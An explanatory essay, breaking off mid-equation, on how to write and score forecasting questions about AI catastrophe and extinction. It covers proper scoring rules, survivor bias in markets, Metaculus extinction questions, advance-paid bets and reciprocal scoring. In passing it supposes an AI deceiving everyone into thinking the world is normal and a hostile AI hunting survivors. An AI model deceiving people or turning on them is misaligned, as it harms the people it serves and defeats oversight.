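# Designing Forecasting Questions About Catastrophic and Long-Term AI Risks That Can Be Resolved and Scored

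## Why extinction and distant outcomes defeat ordinary scoring

A forecasting question asks how likely a stated event is by a stated date, such as a central bank cutting interest rates before July. People answer with a probability, and after the date passes, someone checks what happened and scores the answers. American intelligence agencies have sponsored large tournaments of such questions, and several public websites now run them.

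Researchers who worry about AI would like to score forecasts of its risks in the usual way, because informed people disagree enormously about how dangerous the technology is. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes two inconsistent estimates. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills every human within the next decade above 10%. A set of AI forecasting programs, in a project that involves the psychologist Philip Tetlock, puts the chance that AI kills about a tenth of the world's population by 2050 below 5%. Tetlock's usual remedy for vague forecasts is to tie them to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford writes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone dies. Waiting also works badly for outcomes that are only distant or only rare, though for different reasons in each case.

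### How scoring works

A question is resolvable if somebody can settle it by a stated date, under stated rules, without serious dispute. These rules, called resolution criteria, specify what counts as yes or no, by when, and on whose evidence. For example, "Will it rain tomorrow?" has no resolution criteria, but it can be rewritten as "Will the gauge at the town's airport record at least one millimetre between midnight and midnight?", which includes all of them. Turning a vague concern into a resolvable question is called operationalisation, and it is much harder for a concern such as "AI seeks power". Here, an AI catastrophe means an event caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population. This definition specifies the death toll but leaves a lot of room for dispute about what "caused by" means.

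Now suppose a forecaster says there is a 70% chance of rain. Write q for the reported probability, and let x be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The two common scores are

Quadratic (Brier) score = (q − x)²

Logarithmic score = ln q if it rains, ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Some writers double the formula, which makes no substantive difference. The logarithmic score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so the same forecast scores −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it stays dry.

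Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the penalty is lowest when q = p. For example, a forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%.

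Some scholars would deliberately make the scoring rule penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, since underestimating such a risk is a far worse mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) advise against this in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for a new generation of forecasting tournaments. They would let policy-makers weigh the two kinds of error after the forecasts are in. That seems right, if only because a reader who knows the rule is asymmetric can no longer tell what the forecaster believes.

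Prediction markets also reward accuracy. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a "yes" contract on rain costs 60 cents, a trader who thinks rain is 70% likely expects to make 10 cents on each one, and her buying pushes the price up. A trader who thinks rain is only 50% likely buys "no" at 40 cents, which pushes the "yes" price down. Outsiders can read the price at which trading settles as a probability. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* traces the idea to Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices combine scattered knowledge better than a planner can. By 2007, Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars had argued in a joint statement that such markets could improve public and private decisions.

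Scores and markets alike assume that somebody will be around afterwards to look at the outcome and pay.

### Nobody to pay after extinction

Ask whether humanity will be extinct by 2100. With probability p the answer is yes, and the forecaster ought to suffer a penalty of (1 − q)². Nobody is left to impose it. All that remains of the expected penalty is the part from the worlds where people survive:

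(1 − p) × q²

The forecaster controls only q, and the expression is smallest at q = 0 whatever p is. Someone who believes the probability is 40% and someone who believes it is one in a million both do best by answering zero. The logarithmic score has the same problem, since (1 − p) ln(1 − q) is highest at q = 0.

This is the extreme case of a general result. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper, because the best report then shifts towards whichever outcomes carry more weight. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, let w be how much a score after "yes" matters to the forecaster, relative to a score after "no". The best report is

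q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

Honest reporting is the best strategy when w = 1, and w = 0 gives the extinction result. An AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity falls between the two, because the tournament might not survive it and the prize might not matter much to the winner. If w is a quarter, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% does best by reporting 2.7%.

Scoring forecasts only among survivors rewards people who never predict disaster. Lerch and colleagues studied the opposite mistake, the public habit of judging forecasters only after a disaster, which rewards people who always predict one. In their simulation, a forecaster with a deliberate bias towards high values had an average logarithmic penalty of 5.90 over all outcomes, compared with 1.22 for a perfect forecaster. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the biased forecaster did better, with a penalty of 1.88 compared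 with 2.30.

Many forecasters surely answer honestly anyway, out of pride or because the subject matters to them. But the scoring isn't what motivates them, and it gives an outsider no way to tell careful answers from careless ones.

In a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if humans go extinct is worth nothing to its holder, who would be dead by then. A "no" contract pays out whenever anyone is alive to collect. The essay *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* points out that everyone could therefore buy "no" at a guaranteed profit, and suggests that this is a large part of why the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi don't list such a question. If they listed one, the price of "yes" would fall towards zero and carry no information about the risk.

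The same essay shows the trouble leaking into neighbouring questions. Suppose a contract pays if a die lands on 4, 5 or 6, but a roll of 1 cancels all bets. The event has a probability of 50%, yet the contract is worth 60 cents, because only five outcomes count and three of them pay. Extinction cancels bets in the same way. A trader's break-even price for any event is therefore the probability of that event given survival, which works out at

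P(event) × (1 − P(extinction given the event)) / (1 − P(extinction))

Over a single year the correction is small. In the essay's example, a 3% extinction risk that an invasion of Taiwan would almost remove raises the price of an invasion contract from 9 cents to 9.27 cents. Over decades the correction can be larger. If traders put the risk of extinction by 2060 at 20% overall and 5% with a strong AI treaty, a contract on a treaty with a 40% chance would trade at 47.5 cents.

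However, *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* observes that not every existential disaster kills everyone at once. A nuclear winter, for example, might take years. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed tickets to refuges, whose price could rise with the danger while people are still alive to trade them. That keeps w above zero for some risks. It is less clear what sort of refuge would make a ticket worth buying if the danger were an AI system hunting for survivors.

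### Waiting until 2100

A distant resolution date can leave a market price wrong even if traders will live to collect. Suppose "yes" on some event by 2100 trades at 3 cents, though every informed trader thinks the event impossible. To correct the price, they would have to buy "no" at 97 cents and wait about 74 years to collect $1. Their total gain would be about 3%, or 0.04% a year. A savings account would pay more, so they have no reason to make the trade.

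The distortion can be much larger than 3 cents. At an interest rate of 3.5%, a certain dollar in 2100 is worth about 8 cents today, so a trader who was sure of "no" and planned to hold it to the end would pay at most 8 cents for it. Since "yes" and "no" together cost about a dollar, "no" would cost about 10 cents if "yes" traded at 90, and the trader would have no reason to buy it.

Much shorter waits already distort real prices. In 2025 Polymarket ran a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and "yes" traded for a time at 3%. According to *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, pushing the price down to 1% would have meant locking up more than $1 million until December for a return of about 1%. The essay's best guess is that people bought "yes" because they expected holders of "no" to need cash later for more active markets and sell at a worse price, not because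 they believed Christ would return. "No" bettors ended up earning an annualized 5.5%, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). The 3% price therefore reflected demand for cash rather than the probability of the Second Coming. Similarly, a Kamala Harris victory in safely Republican states like Kentucky traded at around 0.3% in late October 2024 and about 1.5% on election day, only because people wanted their money back.

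Kalshi pays 3.5% interest on cash and open positions, and Polymarket pays a 4% holding reward on selected markets, expressly to keep long-term prices accurate. These payments offset much of the cost of tying up money for years, but Kalshi's interest adds little incentive to correct a price because idle cash earns the same rate. A trader who buys "no" there at 97 cents still earns only 0.04% a year more than one who leaves the money in cash, and takes on seven decades of risk that the exchange will fail, change its rate or misjudge the outcome.

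Delay also biases the reports of forecasters who are motivated by scores, but in the opposite direction from extinction. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider events that could happen on any day before a deadline. Forecasters can receive their reward early if the event happens, but must wait until the deadline if it doesn't. A forecaster who prefers earlier rewards will give more weight to the early outcome, so w rises above 1 and the best report rises with it. They tested this using the records of 202 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site that awards reputation points. When these forecasters gave a probability of 25%, events with a fixed date happened 23.2% of the time, while events that could happen early did so only 17.1% of the time. The gap remained after reweighting by topic and when comparing forecasts within each forecaster's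 own record. Impatience may not fully explain it, because unscheduled events are mostly breaks with the status quo, such as a ceasefire or a resignation, and people may expect too many of those.

For a question about AI catastrophe by 2100, discounting raises the forecast a person should report to maximize her score, while the risk that no scorekeepers survive lowers it. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 5%, discounts the future at 3% a year, and expects any catastrophe to happen around 2040. If the scorekeepers are certain to survive it, the report that maximizes her expected discounted score is about 24%. If they have an even chance of surviving, it is 13%, and if they are certain to die, it is zero. An outsider who sees only her report cannot recover the 5%.

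### Too few catastrophes to learn from

Even when forecasters are honest and paid promptly, rare events provide very little evidence about who is right. Suppose one forecaster answers 1% to every question on a long list, and another answers 0.1%. In logarithmic score, the first gains ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303 on the second each time an event happens and loses ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.00905 each time one doesn't. The difference between their total scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, as the working in Lerch and colleagues shows, so a lead of ln 20, or about 3.00, means that the observed outcomes are 20 times as likely under the leader's probabilities as under the other forecaster's.

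If 1% is the right figure, the first forecaster gains on average

0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.0141 per question

and needs about 213 questions to build that lead. If 0.1% is right, the second gains

0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.0067 per question

and needs about 445. A tenfold disagreement in the middle of the scale is far easier to settle. Telling 50% from 5% at the same odds takes four to six questions.

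Those are averages, and luck matters a great deal. If the true rate is 1%, a run of 213 questions can turn out like this:

| Events in 213 questions | Chance of this | What the record then favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.1%, by 7 to 1 |
| 1 | 25% | 1%, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 27% | 1%, by 15 to 1 |
| 3 or more | 36% | 1%, by 150 to 1 or better |

So the evidence favors the better forecaster by at least 20 to 1 only about a third of the time, and in one run out of eight it favors the worse one. A different scoring rule won't fix this, because no test between two fixed hypotheses has more power than the likelihood ratio. The number of questions needed grows in proportion as the probabilities shrink, so telling 0.1% from 0.01% takes roughly 2,100 to 4,500 questions. Seismologists face the same problem and work on that scale. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021)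 compares forecasts with probabilities near 0.001 over 2,000 to 20,000 separate cells.

All of this assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI are highly correlated because one surprise in the technology could change the outcomes of dozens of them. Correlated questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Even with 100 independent questions, a fairly large gap in skill between two forecasters reached statistical significance less than half the time in the simulation behind *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*.

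The best evidence for forecasting skill comes from Tetlock's research programme, which identified superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. But its questions were ones their writers judged to be between 10% and 90% likely, as Tetlock, Lu and Mellers acknowledge in *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb. They concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the programme's gains to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody had tested its methods on extreme risks. Critics argue that it might take centuries to learn which forecasters are well calibrated on such risks, and the paper answers that society has to set priorities among catastrophes anyway, and that doing so without stated probabilities only hides the guesswork. This is a good argument for asking the questions, but it gives no reason to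 trust any particular answer.

The choice of scoring rule does matter, because errors on rare events barely affect a forecaster's average Brier score. A forecaster who says 0.1% when the true probability is 1% loses an expected 0.00008 per question relative to giving the true probability, about a thirtieth of the loss from saying 55% on a fair coin. Karger and colleagues therefore prefer the logarithmic score for existential risks. It separates small probabilities more sharply and gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible if it then happens.

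Simulations can generate more rare events to forecast. Karger and colleagues proposed training forecasters in simulated worlds, where they could practise on probabilities below 1%, and *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) scores AI models on simulated worlds that include rare outcomes. Over longer horizons, the models set their upper estimates too low, so extreme results exceeded those estimates too often. It is unclear whether skill in a simulation carries over to the real world, and good calibration on ordinary questions is known to be a poor guide to calibration on rare ones. For quantities with no natural ceiling, part of the difficulty is mathematical. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) builds on a proof that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one that is wrong only in its extremes. The paper works with rainfall, but death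 tolls pose the same problem.

### Rigour against relevance

Whether AI causes human extinction by 2100 is an ultimate question, meaning that it is what people care about but is distant or impossible to score. A proxy question is a nearer, resolvable one chosen because its answer should bear on the ultimate question, such as whether an AI system will pass some test of dangerous ability by 2028. Karger and colleagues describe the choice between them as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question that resolves soon enough to score may not matter much.

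Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with nuclear war. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of extinction, but its probability is perhaps below 0.001%, so a question about it will almost certainly resolve "no" and forecasters will learn nothing from it. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea that kills a few people is far likelier, at 1% to 10%, but would barely change the long-run risk. Useful questions lie between the two, and finding them takes judgement that no scoring rule can supply. Karger and colleagues recommend a mixed portfolio, in which some questions are easy to score but of doubtful relevance and others are plainly relevant but hard to score. This spreads the risk of choosing badly, but it doesn't show how a change in the first group should affect anyone's view of the second. For that, forecasters need conditional questions, which ask how likely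 one event is if another happens. For example, how likely is extinction if an AI system passes the test in 2028, and how likely is it if it doesn't?

Each remedy involves a different compromise. Some keep the ultimate question but change who pays or when. In a bet recorded by Econlib (2017), the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in advance and collects only if the world still exists in 2030. Other remedies keep the question but use people's judgement in place of the outcome. Some of these use intersubjective scoring, mainly reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Others have a panel of judges or later forecasters settle the answer. A further group replaces the ultimate question with proxies and uses conditional questions to measure each proxy's value of information, meaning how much a person expects its answer to change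 their estimate of the catastrophe's probability. Graded incident questions start with harms small enough to happen while forecasts are still being scored, then ask about progressively larger ones.

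## Extinction questions on public platforms and bets paid in advance

Metaculus, the public forecasting site, asks its users, "will there be zero living humans on planet earth on January 1, 2100?" Sempere (2021), in *Fixed typos*, copied the wording into a public database of forecasts. The question defines a human as a biological creature who descends by live births from the humans of about 2000, or who could have viable children with them. AIs and computer emulations of people don't count. Read literally, the question would resolve "yes" if everyone were living happily on Mars or as computer emulations. In a note, the question's writer acknowledges the scoring problem but offers no remedy beyond asking users to "predict in good faith".

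### What Metaculus users answer

In January 2025, the community prediction on Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* was 1%, from 1,285 forecasters, with a range of 0.1% to 8%. The median was also 1% in July 2019, but the mean was 8%, so a minority must have given far higher answers. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* (Dickens, 2025) reported a community prediction of 0.3% in July 2025, and a reader found it at 0.5% less than two weeks later.

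The site's Ragnarök series, which a user called Tamay began in October 2018, splits the risk into steps. Tamay (2021), in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, defines a catastrophe as a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years, and near-extinction as such a fall that reaches 95% within 25 years. The headline question, by Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, covers catastrophes of every kind. Further questions ask whether AI would be the cause, and whether an AI catastrophe would go on to near-extinction. Multiplying the three answers gives an implied probability that AI nearly wipes out humanity by 2100:

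| Question | About October 2024 | August to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Will a catastrophe happen by 2100? | 30% | 35% |
| If so, will AI be the cause? | 37% | 27% |
| If AI is the cause, will at least 95% of people be lost? | 68% | 22% |
| Implied chance of near-extinction from AI | 7.5% | 2.1% |

Most of the drop comes from the last question, and it is hard to believe that informed opinion changed that much in a year. When 226 people had answered the question on near-extinction from AI in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, the median was 68%. When 241 had answered, the median on Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) page was 45%, with a range of 13% to 86%. When answers vary this widely, a few new or revised ones can move the median a long way.

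Users have often complained that the answers contradict each other. Dickens compared the 0.3% for extinction with the Ragnarök series, which he calculated implied a 12.16% chance of losing more than 95% of the population. A reader replied that these are different events. By the reader's count the series implied only 3.5%, and someone might well think that a world reduced to 400 million people has a one in seven chance of losing the rest. That defence holds up fairly well, because forecasters on a separate Metaculus question put the chance of extinction after such a fall at 22%, and 22% of 3.5% is 0.8%, close to the direct answer of 0.3%. More worryingly, the 12.16% and the 3.5% describe the same event, on the same site, in the same month. Either the two writers multiplied different questions or the numbers had changed between their visits.

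Other pairs are harder to reconcile. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (Aldred, 2024) has a median of 2% from 142 forecasters. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can. If AGI arrives before 2095, extinction within five years of it is also extinction by 2100. A 1% answer to the broader question is therefore consistent with this median only if the chance of AGI before 2095 is 50% or less, which is far below what Metaculus users usually say. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) also has a forecast of 2%. That is almost as high as the 2.1% implied for near-extinction from AI, though falling below 5,000 people is a much more extreme outcome. Rounding hides part of these gaps, and different people answer each question, so the gaps don't show that any one forecaster is confused. But a reader can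 still get quite different risk estimates from one site by choosing which question to quote.

The community forecast also depends on how individual forecasts are averaged. Metaculus's ordinary community forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 15% in 2023, up from 6% a year earlier, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Metaculus also calculates a forecast that gives more weight to users with better records, which Tamay reported was 6.16% in September 2023, up from 3.06%. Users with better records may see less danger, and they may also be better at noticing which answers score well.

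### What an honest answer costs

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a logarithmic score, so on the extinction question, which only survivors could score, an answer near zero does best. Suppose someone who believes 5% reports 0.1%. If humanity survives, the dishonest answer gains

ln(0.999) − ln(0.95) = 0.050

That gain comes in 2100. In the comments on Tamay's post, a reader called Pablo estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will still exist then, a 1% chance that the forecaster will be alive, and a 15% chance that a living forecaster with a surviving account would care. The product is about one in 10,000, so the expected gain from lying is about 0.000005. That is too small to motivate anyone to lie or to spend an afternoon researching the question, so the answers depend on forecasters' conscience and curiosity.

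Forecasts can also depend on what other users seem to be doing. One Metaculus comment, labelled "pseudo humorous" by its writer, said the optimal strategy was to enter the lowest possible probability. Linch, a frequent user of the site, warned that some forecasters take such advice seriously, and thought that one of Linch's own comments had arguably moved the community's estimate by about 10%. Pablo's calculation is less reassuring for questions that resolve sooner, as Pablo conceded. Aldred's question is due to resolve in 2036, when most of its forecasters will probably be alive and some will still care about their points. A closer deadline gives forecasters more reason to make an honest effort on most questions, but on extinction questions it also gives them more reason to underreport.

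### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets on extinction cannot collect after winning, so the optimist can pay at the start. In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030.

The terms, which Econlib printed in full, address several possible disputes. Caplan wins if any biological humans are alive on the Earth's surface. He also wins if a person deliberately ended the world with an AI under that person's control. If everything looks normal, the world counts as not ended, even though an AI might be deceiving everyone. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if that heir inherits more than $200. These rules make the bet easy to settle but narrow, since Caplan would win even if AI had killed nine people in ten.

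To find the break-even probability, let p be the chance that AI ends the world before 2030, and let r be the real annual return that makes a person indifferent between money now and money later. The bet runs for almost 13 years. Caplan's $100 is therefore worth 100(1 + r)¹³ in 2030 terms, and he gets back $200 with probability 1 − p. The two sides are equal when

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

With no interest, the break-even probability is 50%. At a 2% return, (1.02)¹³ is 1.294 and the break-even falls to 35%. At 5% it is only 6%, and at 5.5% it is about zero, because money doubles in 13 years at that rate. On this calculation, Caplan expects to gain if he thinks p is below the break-even, and Yudkowsky expects to gain if he thinks it is above.

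Even this formula overstates how informative the bet is. Suppose Caplan would otherwise have left the $100 in a fund until 2030. If the world ended first, the fund would be as useless to him as Yudkowsky's debt. The chance of doom then doesn't affect his choice, and he should take the bet whenever the fund would earn less than 5.5%. Caplan said much the same when he announced the bet, calling it primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%. The value of p matters only to someone who would otherwise have spent the money before the world ended, and r then measures that person's impatience. Likewise, Yudkowsky benefits from being right only if he spends the $100 before the world ends.

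For Yudkowsky, the bet is a loan at 5.5% above inflation. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differs from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. A person with credit-card debt could sensibly accept Yudkowsky's terms while thinking doom impossible. An outsider therefore can't infer a minimum for the borrower's probability of doom from the bet without knowing the interest rate he could get elsewhere.

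The risk of default makes the bet's terms an even weaker guide to what the parties believe about extinction. One commenter thought the bet's value depended most on whether the parties would remember and bother to settle. If Caplan expects a 20% chance of not being paid in a surviving world, his break-even probability of extinction at a 2% return falls from 35% to 19%. Another commenter suspected that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness was tied to his beliefs about AI. This seems plausible, since people who expect the world to end have less reason to save for a debt due afterwards.

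Holding the money in escrow would defeat the purpose of paying in advance, because the pessimist needs to spend it before the catastrophe. Escrow can also be expensive. Long Bets, a site that holds stakes for charity, charges a $50 prediction fee and gives half of the investment growth to the foundation that runs it, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*.

The stake was also small. A hundred dollars over 13 years is less than $8 a year, and public attention was probably worth more than that to both men. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He proposed the wager as a half-joking way to use Caplan's luck to help humanity survive, and said it did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance on my part". His explanation is a good reason not to quote the bet's odds as his probability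 of doom.

A commenter on Caplan's announcement reported an older and even smaller bet on a more specific outcome. In 2008, the commenter said, they paid Yudkowsky $10 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that is not aligned with human values and the world survives it. Ignoring interest and the risk of default, Yudkowsky expects to profit if he puts the chance of that combination below 1%. He could hold that view because he thinks survival is unlikely or because he thinks such an AI will never exist, but anyone who knows his view on whether it will exist can infer something about his view on survival.

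Caplan found nobody else to take his terms until 2026. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying Greg Colburn $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. With less than four years to run, interest matters much less:

| Real annual return | Break-even, 2017 bet | Break-even, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | about 46% |
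| 5% | 6% | about 40% |

Viewed as a loan, Colburn's side of the bet carries an interest rate of more than 19% a year above inflation. Few people would borrow at that rate unless they were pessimistic or desperate, so his acceptance is better evidence of belief than Yudkowsky's was. Still, $250 is a small enough sum that he may have accepted just to make a point.

Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and that anyone who took the view seriously would. That conclusion is hasty, because someone who puts doom by 2030 at 25% still sees a 75% chance of being alive and in debt afterward. Ordinary lenders also want monthly payments that begin immediately, and banks don't offer unsecured loans with nothing due until after the predicted apocalypse. Caplan himself offers such terms, but only for a small amount.

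### Tickets to refuges

In 2008, Robin Hanson proposed refuge tickets, which would give the winner a place in a stocked shelter instead of money. Dollars may be worthless after a collapse, but a place in a shelter would be very valuable. Each ticket would admit its holder during a stated period, so anyone who feared a disaster in that period would want to buy one.

Roughly, a ticket is worth

price = P(disaster) × P(the refuge saves its occupants) × value of a place

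The price alone would not reveal the probability, because a $500 ticket might reflect a 1% risk and a place worth $50,000, or a 0.1% risk and a place worth $500,000. Rich buyers would also push the price up even if they knew nothing about the risk. Changes in the price would be easier to interpret. If it doubled in a week while the shelter and its likely customers stayed the same, traders would presumably think the risk had about doubled. Tickets valid only if governments signed a particular treaty could show whether traders expected the treaty to help.

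The middle term limits the idea for AI. If no shelter could protect people from a hostile AI system, a ticket would be nearly worthless however likely the attack was. The price could even fall as traders became more afraid, if their fear shifted from war to AI. The scheme also needs real refuges whose guards will honor a ticket during a catastrophe.

### Interest rates as a signal

Some forecasters disagree more about whether AI's transformation of the economy will be good for people than about whether it will happen. Caplan has a $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on whether AI brings dramatic change by the end of 2044. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky is undecided about whether the change will be dramatically good or dramatically bad, and that one way for Karnofsky to win is for world output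 to reach at least four times an earlier level. Caplan judges whether such a change has plausibly happened.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that the bond market already takes bets of this kind. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, they reason that people who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and that people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save either. In both cases fewer people lend and more want to borrow, so real interest rates should rise well before the event. A textbook version of the relationship is

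r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is ordinary impatience, δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no extinction risk, the real rate is 3%. Adding a 2% annual risk of extinction raises the rate to 5%, and so does increasing expected growth to 4% without that risk.

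The attraction of 30-year government bonds is that they already trade in an enormous market. According to Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, too few firms want to hedge against AI's effects on jobs for dedicated markets to form unaided. Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys from many countries, Chow and his co-authors found that higher growth expectations go with higher long-term real interest rates. When they first set out the argument in 2023, they concluded that investors were not expecting transformative AI of either kind within decades.

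The signal is strong only for large and imminent dangers. A 50% chance of extinction spread evenly over five years means an annual δ of about 14%, which would be impossible to miss. A 20% chance spread over 30 years adds only

−ln(0.8) / 30 = 0.74 percentage points a year

That would be an alarming level of risk, yet the real yield on 30-year American bonds moved by much more than this between 2021 and 2023, rising from below zero to above 2% as central banks fought inflation. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect extinction or explosive growth in the next few years, but poor evidence about whether they see a one-in-five risk by the 2050s. High rates would also be ambiguous, because government deficits or a rush to build data centers could raise them, and under the equation they would rise whether investors expected extinction or explosive growth.

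The people who know most about the danger also may not move the price. A trader who sells long-term bonds because she expects extinction makes money only if other traders come to agree with her early enough for her to spend the profit. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* records two common answers to why believers in AI doom don't trade on it. Some say they did, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and got rich. Others say that markets can't price an event nobody can foresee. But buying Nvidia shares is a bet on heavy spending on AI and pays nothing for being right about extinction. Some people may also respond to AI by saving more, because they expect to lose their jobs or want to own capital before wages fall, and that would push interest rates down.

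In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If each release had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner, yields should have risen. In a standard model, the fall means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. Two years of releases is a small sample, and other news also moves bonds, but anyone who wants to infer AI risk from interest rates still has to explain why yields fell after the AI news with the clearest dates.

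### Forecasts scored after decades

All these schemes are meant to avoid a long wait, partly because little is known about how well people forecast over decades. Dickens cites a literature review in which Luke Muehlhauser found no good data on long-range forecasters, and an analysis in which Metaculus predictions were less accurate over longer horizons.

Tetlock and three colleagues have since scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Their 2023 paper, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, covers forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which countries' borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders, and accuracy decayed faster on topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range. So expertise can still improve forecasts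 over long horizons, at least on subjects that change slowly and have some history to learn from.

The researchers also recalculated the scores for alternative histories. If Iran had obtained a nuclear weapon before 2022, the specialists' advantage would have grown, while a nuclear war before 2022 would have erased it. Even after twenty-five years, one rare event could have overturned the ranking. Those forecasters had past cases to draw on, whereas forecasters of AI catastrophe have none, and AI changes far faster than national borders.

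## Reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If waiting 25 years can leave a ranking of forecasters in doubt, an organizer might do better to score forecasts without waiting for the event. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer, which the organizer can check within days. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) developed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* and tested it twice. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Ezra Karger directs research, used it in a tournament on existential risks, including AI.

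### Who predicts whom

The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that have no contact with each other. Team members research a question, argue about it among themselves, and each submit a forecast. The organizer then finds each team's median and pays each person according to how close she came to the other team's median. The prize shrinks as this penalty grows:

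penalty = (own forecast − other team's median)²

Suppose the five members of team B put the chance of some event at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 40%. Their median is 2%, which the 40% answer barely affects, although it raises the average to 9.6%. A member of team A who answered 3% has a penalty of 0.0001, and one who answered 10% has a penalty 64 times as large. Team B's members were also trying to match team A, so nobody's payment depends on whether the event happens.

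John Maynard Keynes described a similar contest in 1936, in which newspaper readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. He used it to explain how stock prices can drift away from what the stocks are worth. Karger and his co-authors hope that a contest among careful people will instead bring forecasts closer to the truth.

### Why honest effort is supposed to pay

In one example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If everyone answers zero, nobody gains by switching, because the answers would no longer match. The same is true of 100 million and 500 million, so the prize alone gives them no reason to do the work.

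Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy solutions with two assumptions. The first is that Anna always does the work and the others know that someone like her is taking part. The second is that everyone expects people who do the work to arrive at the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by working out what Anna will find. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer that people can settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

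The assumption that hard work leads everyone to the same number is reasonable for next month's COVID-19 cases but much less so for AI risk, where people who have studied the question for years disagree by a factor of 100. Forecasters can also easily find a medium-effort answer, because several well-known authors have published their probabilities.

A more general model lets effort vary. A forecaster who spends effort e gets a noisy estimate of the true answer θ, with variance 1/e. She reports f, and her payoff is

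−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here α is how much she cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize, f̄ is the average of everyone's reports, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. Her best report is a weighted average:

f = [α × (her best guess of θ) + π × (her best guess of f̄)] / (α + π)

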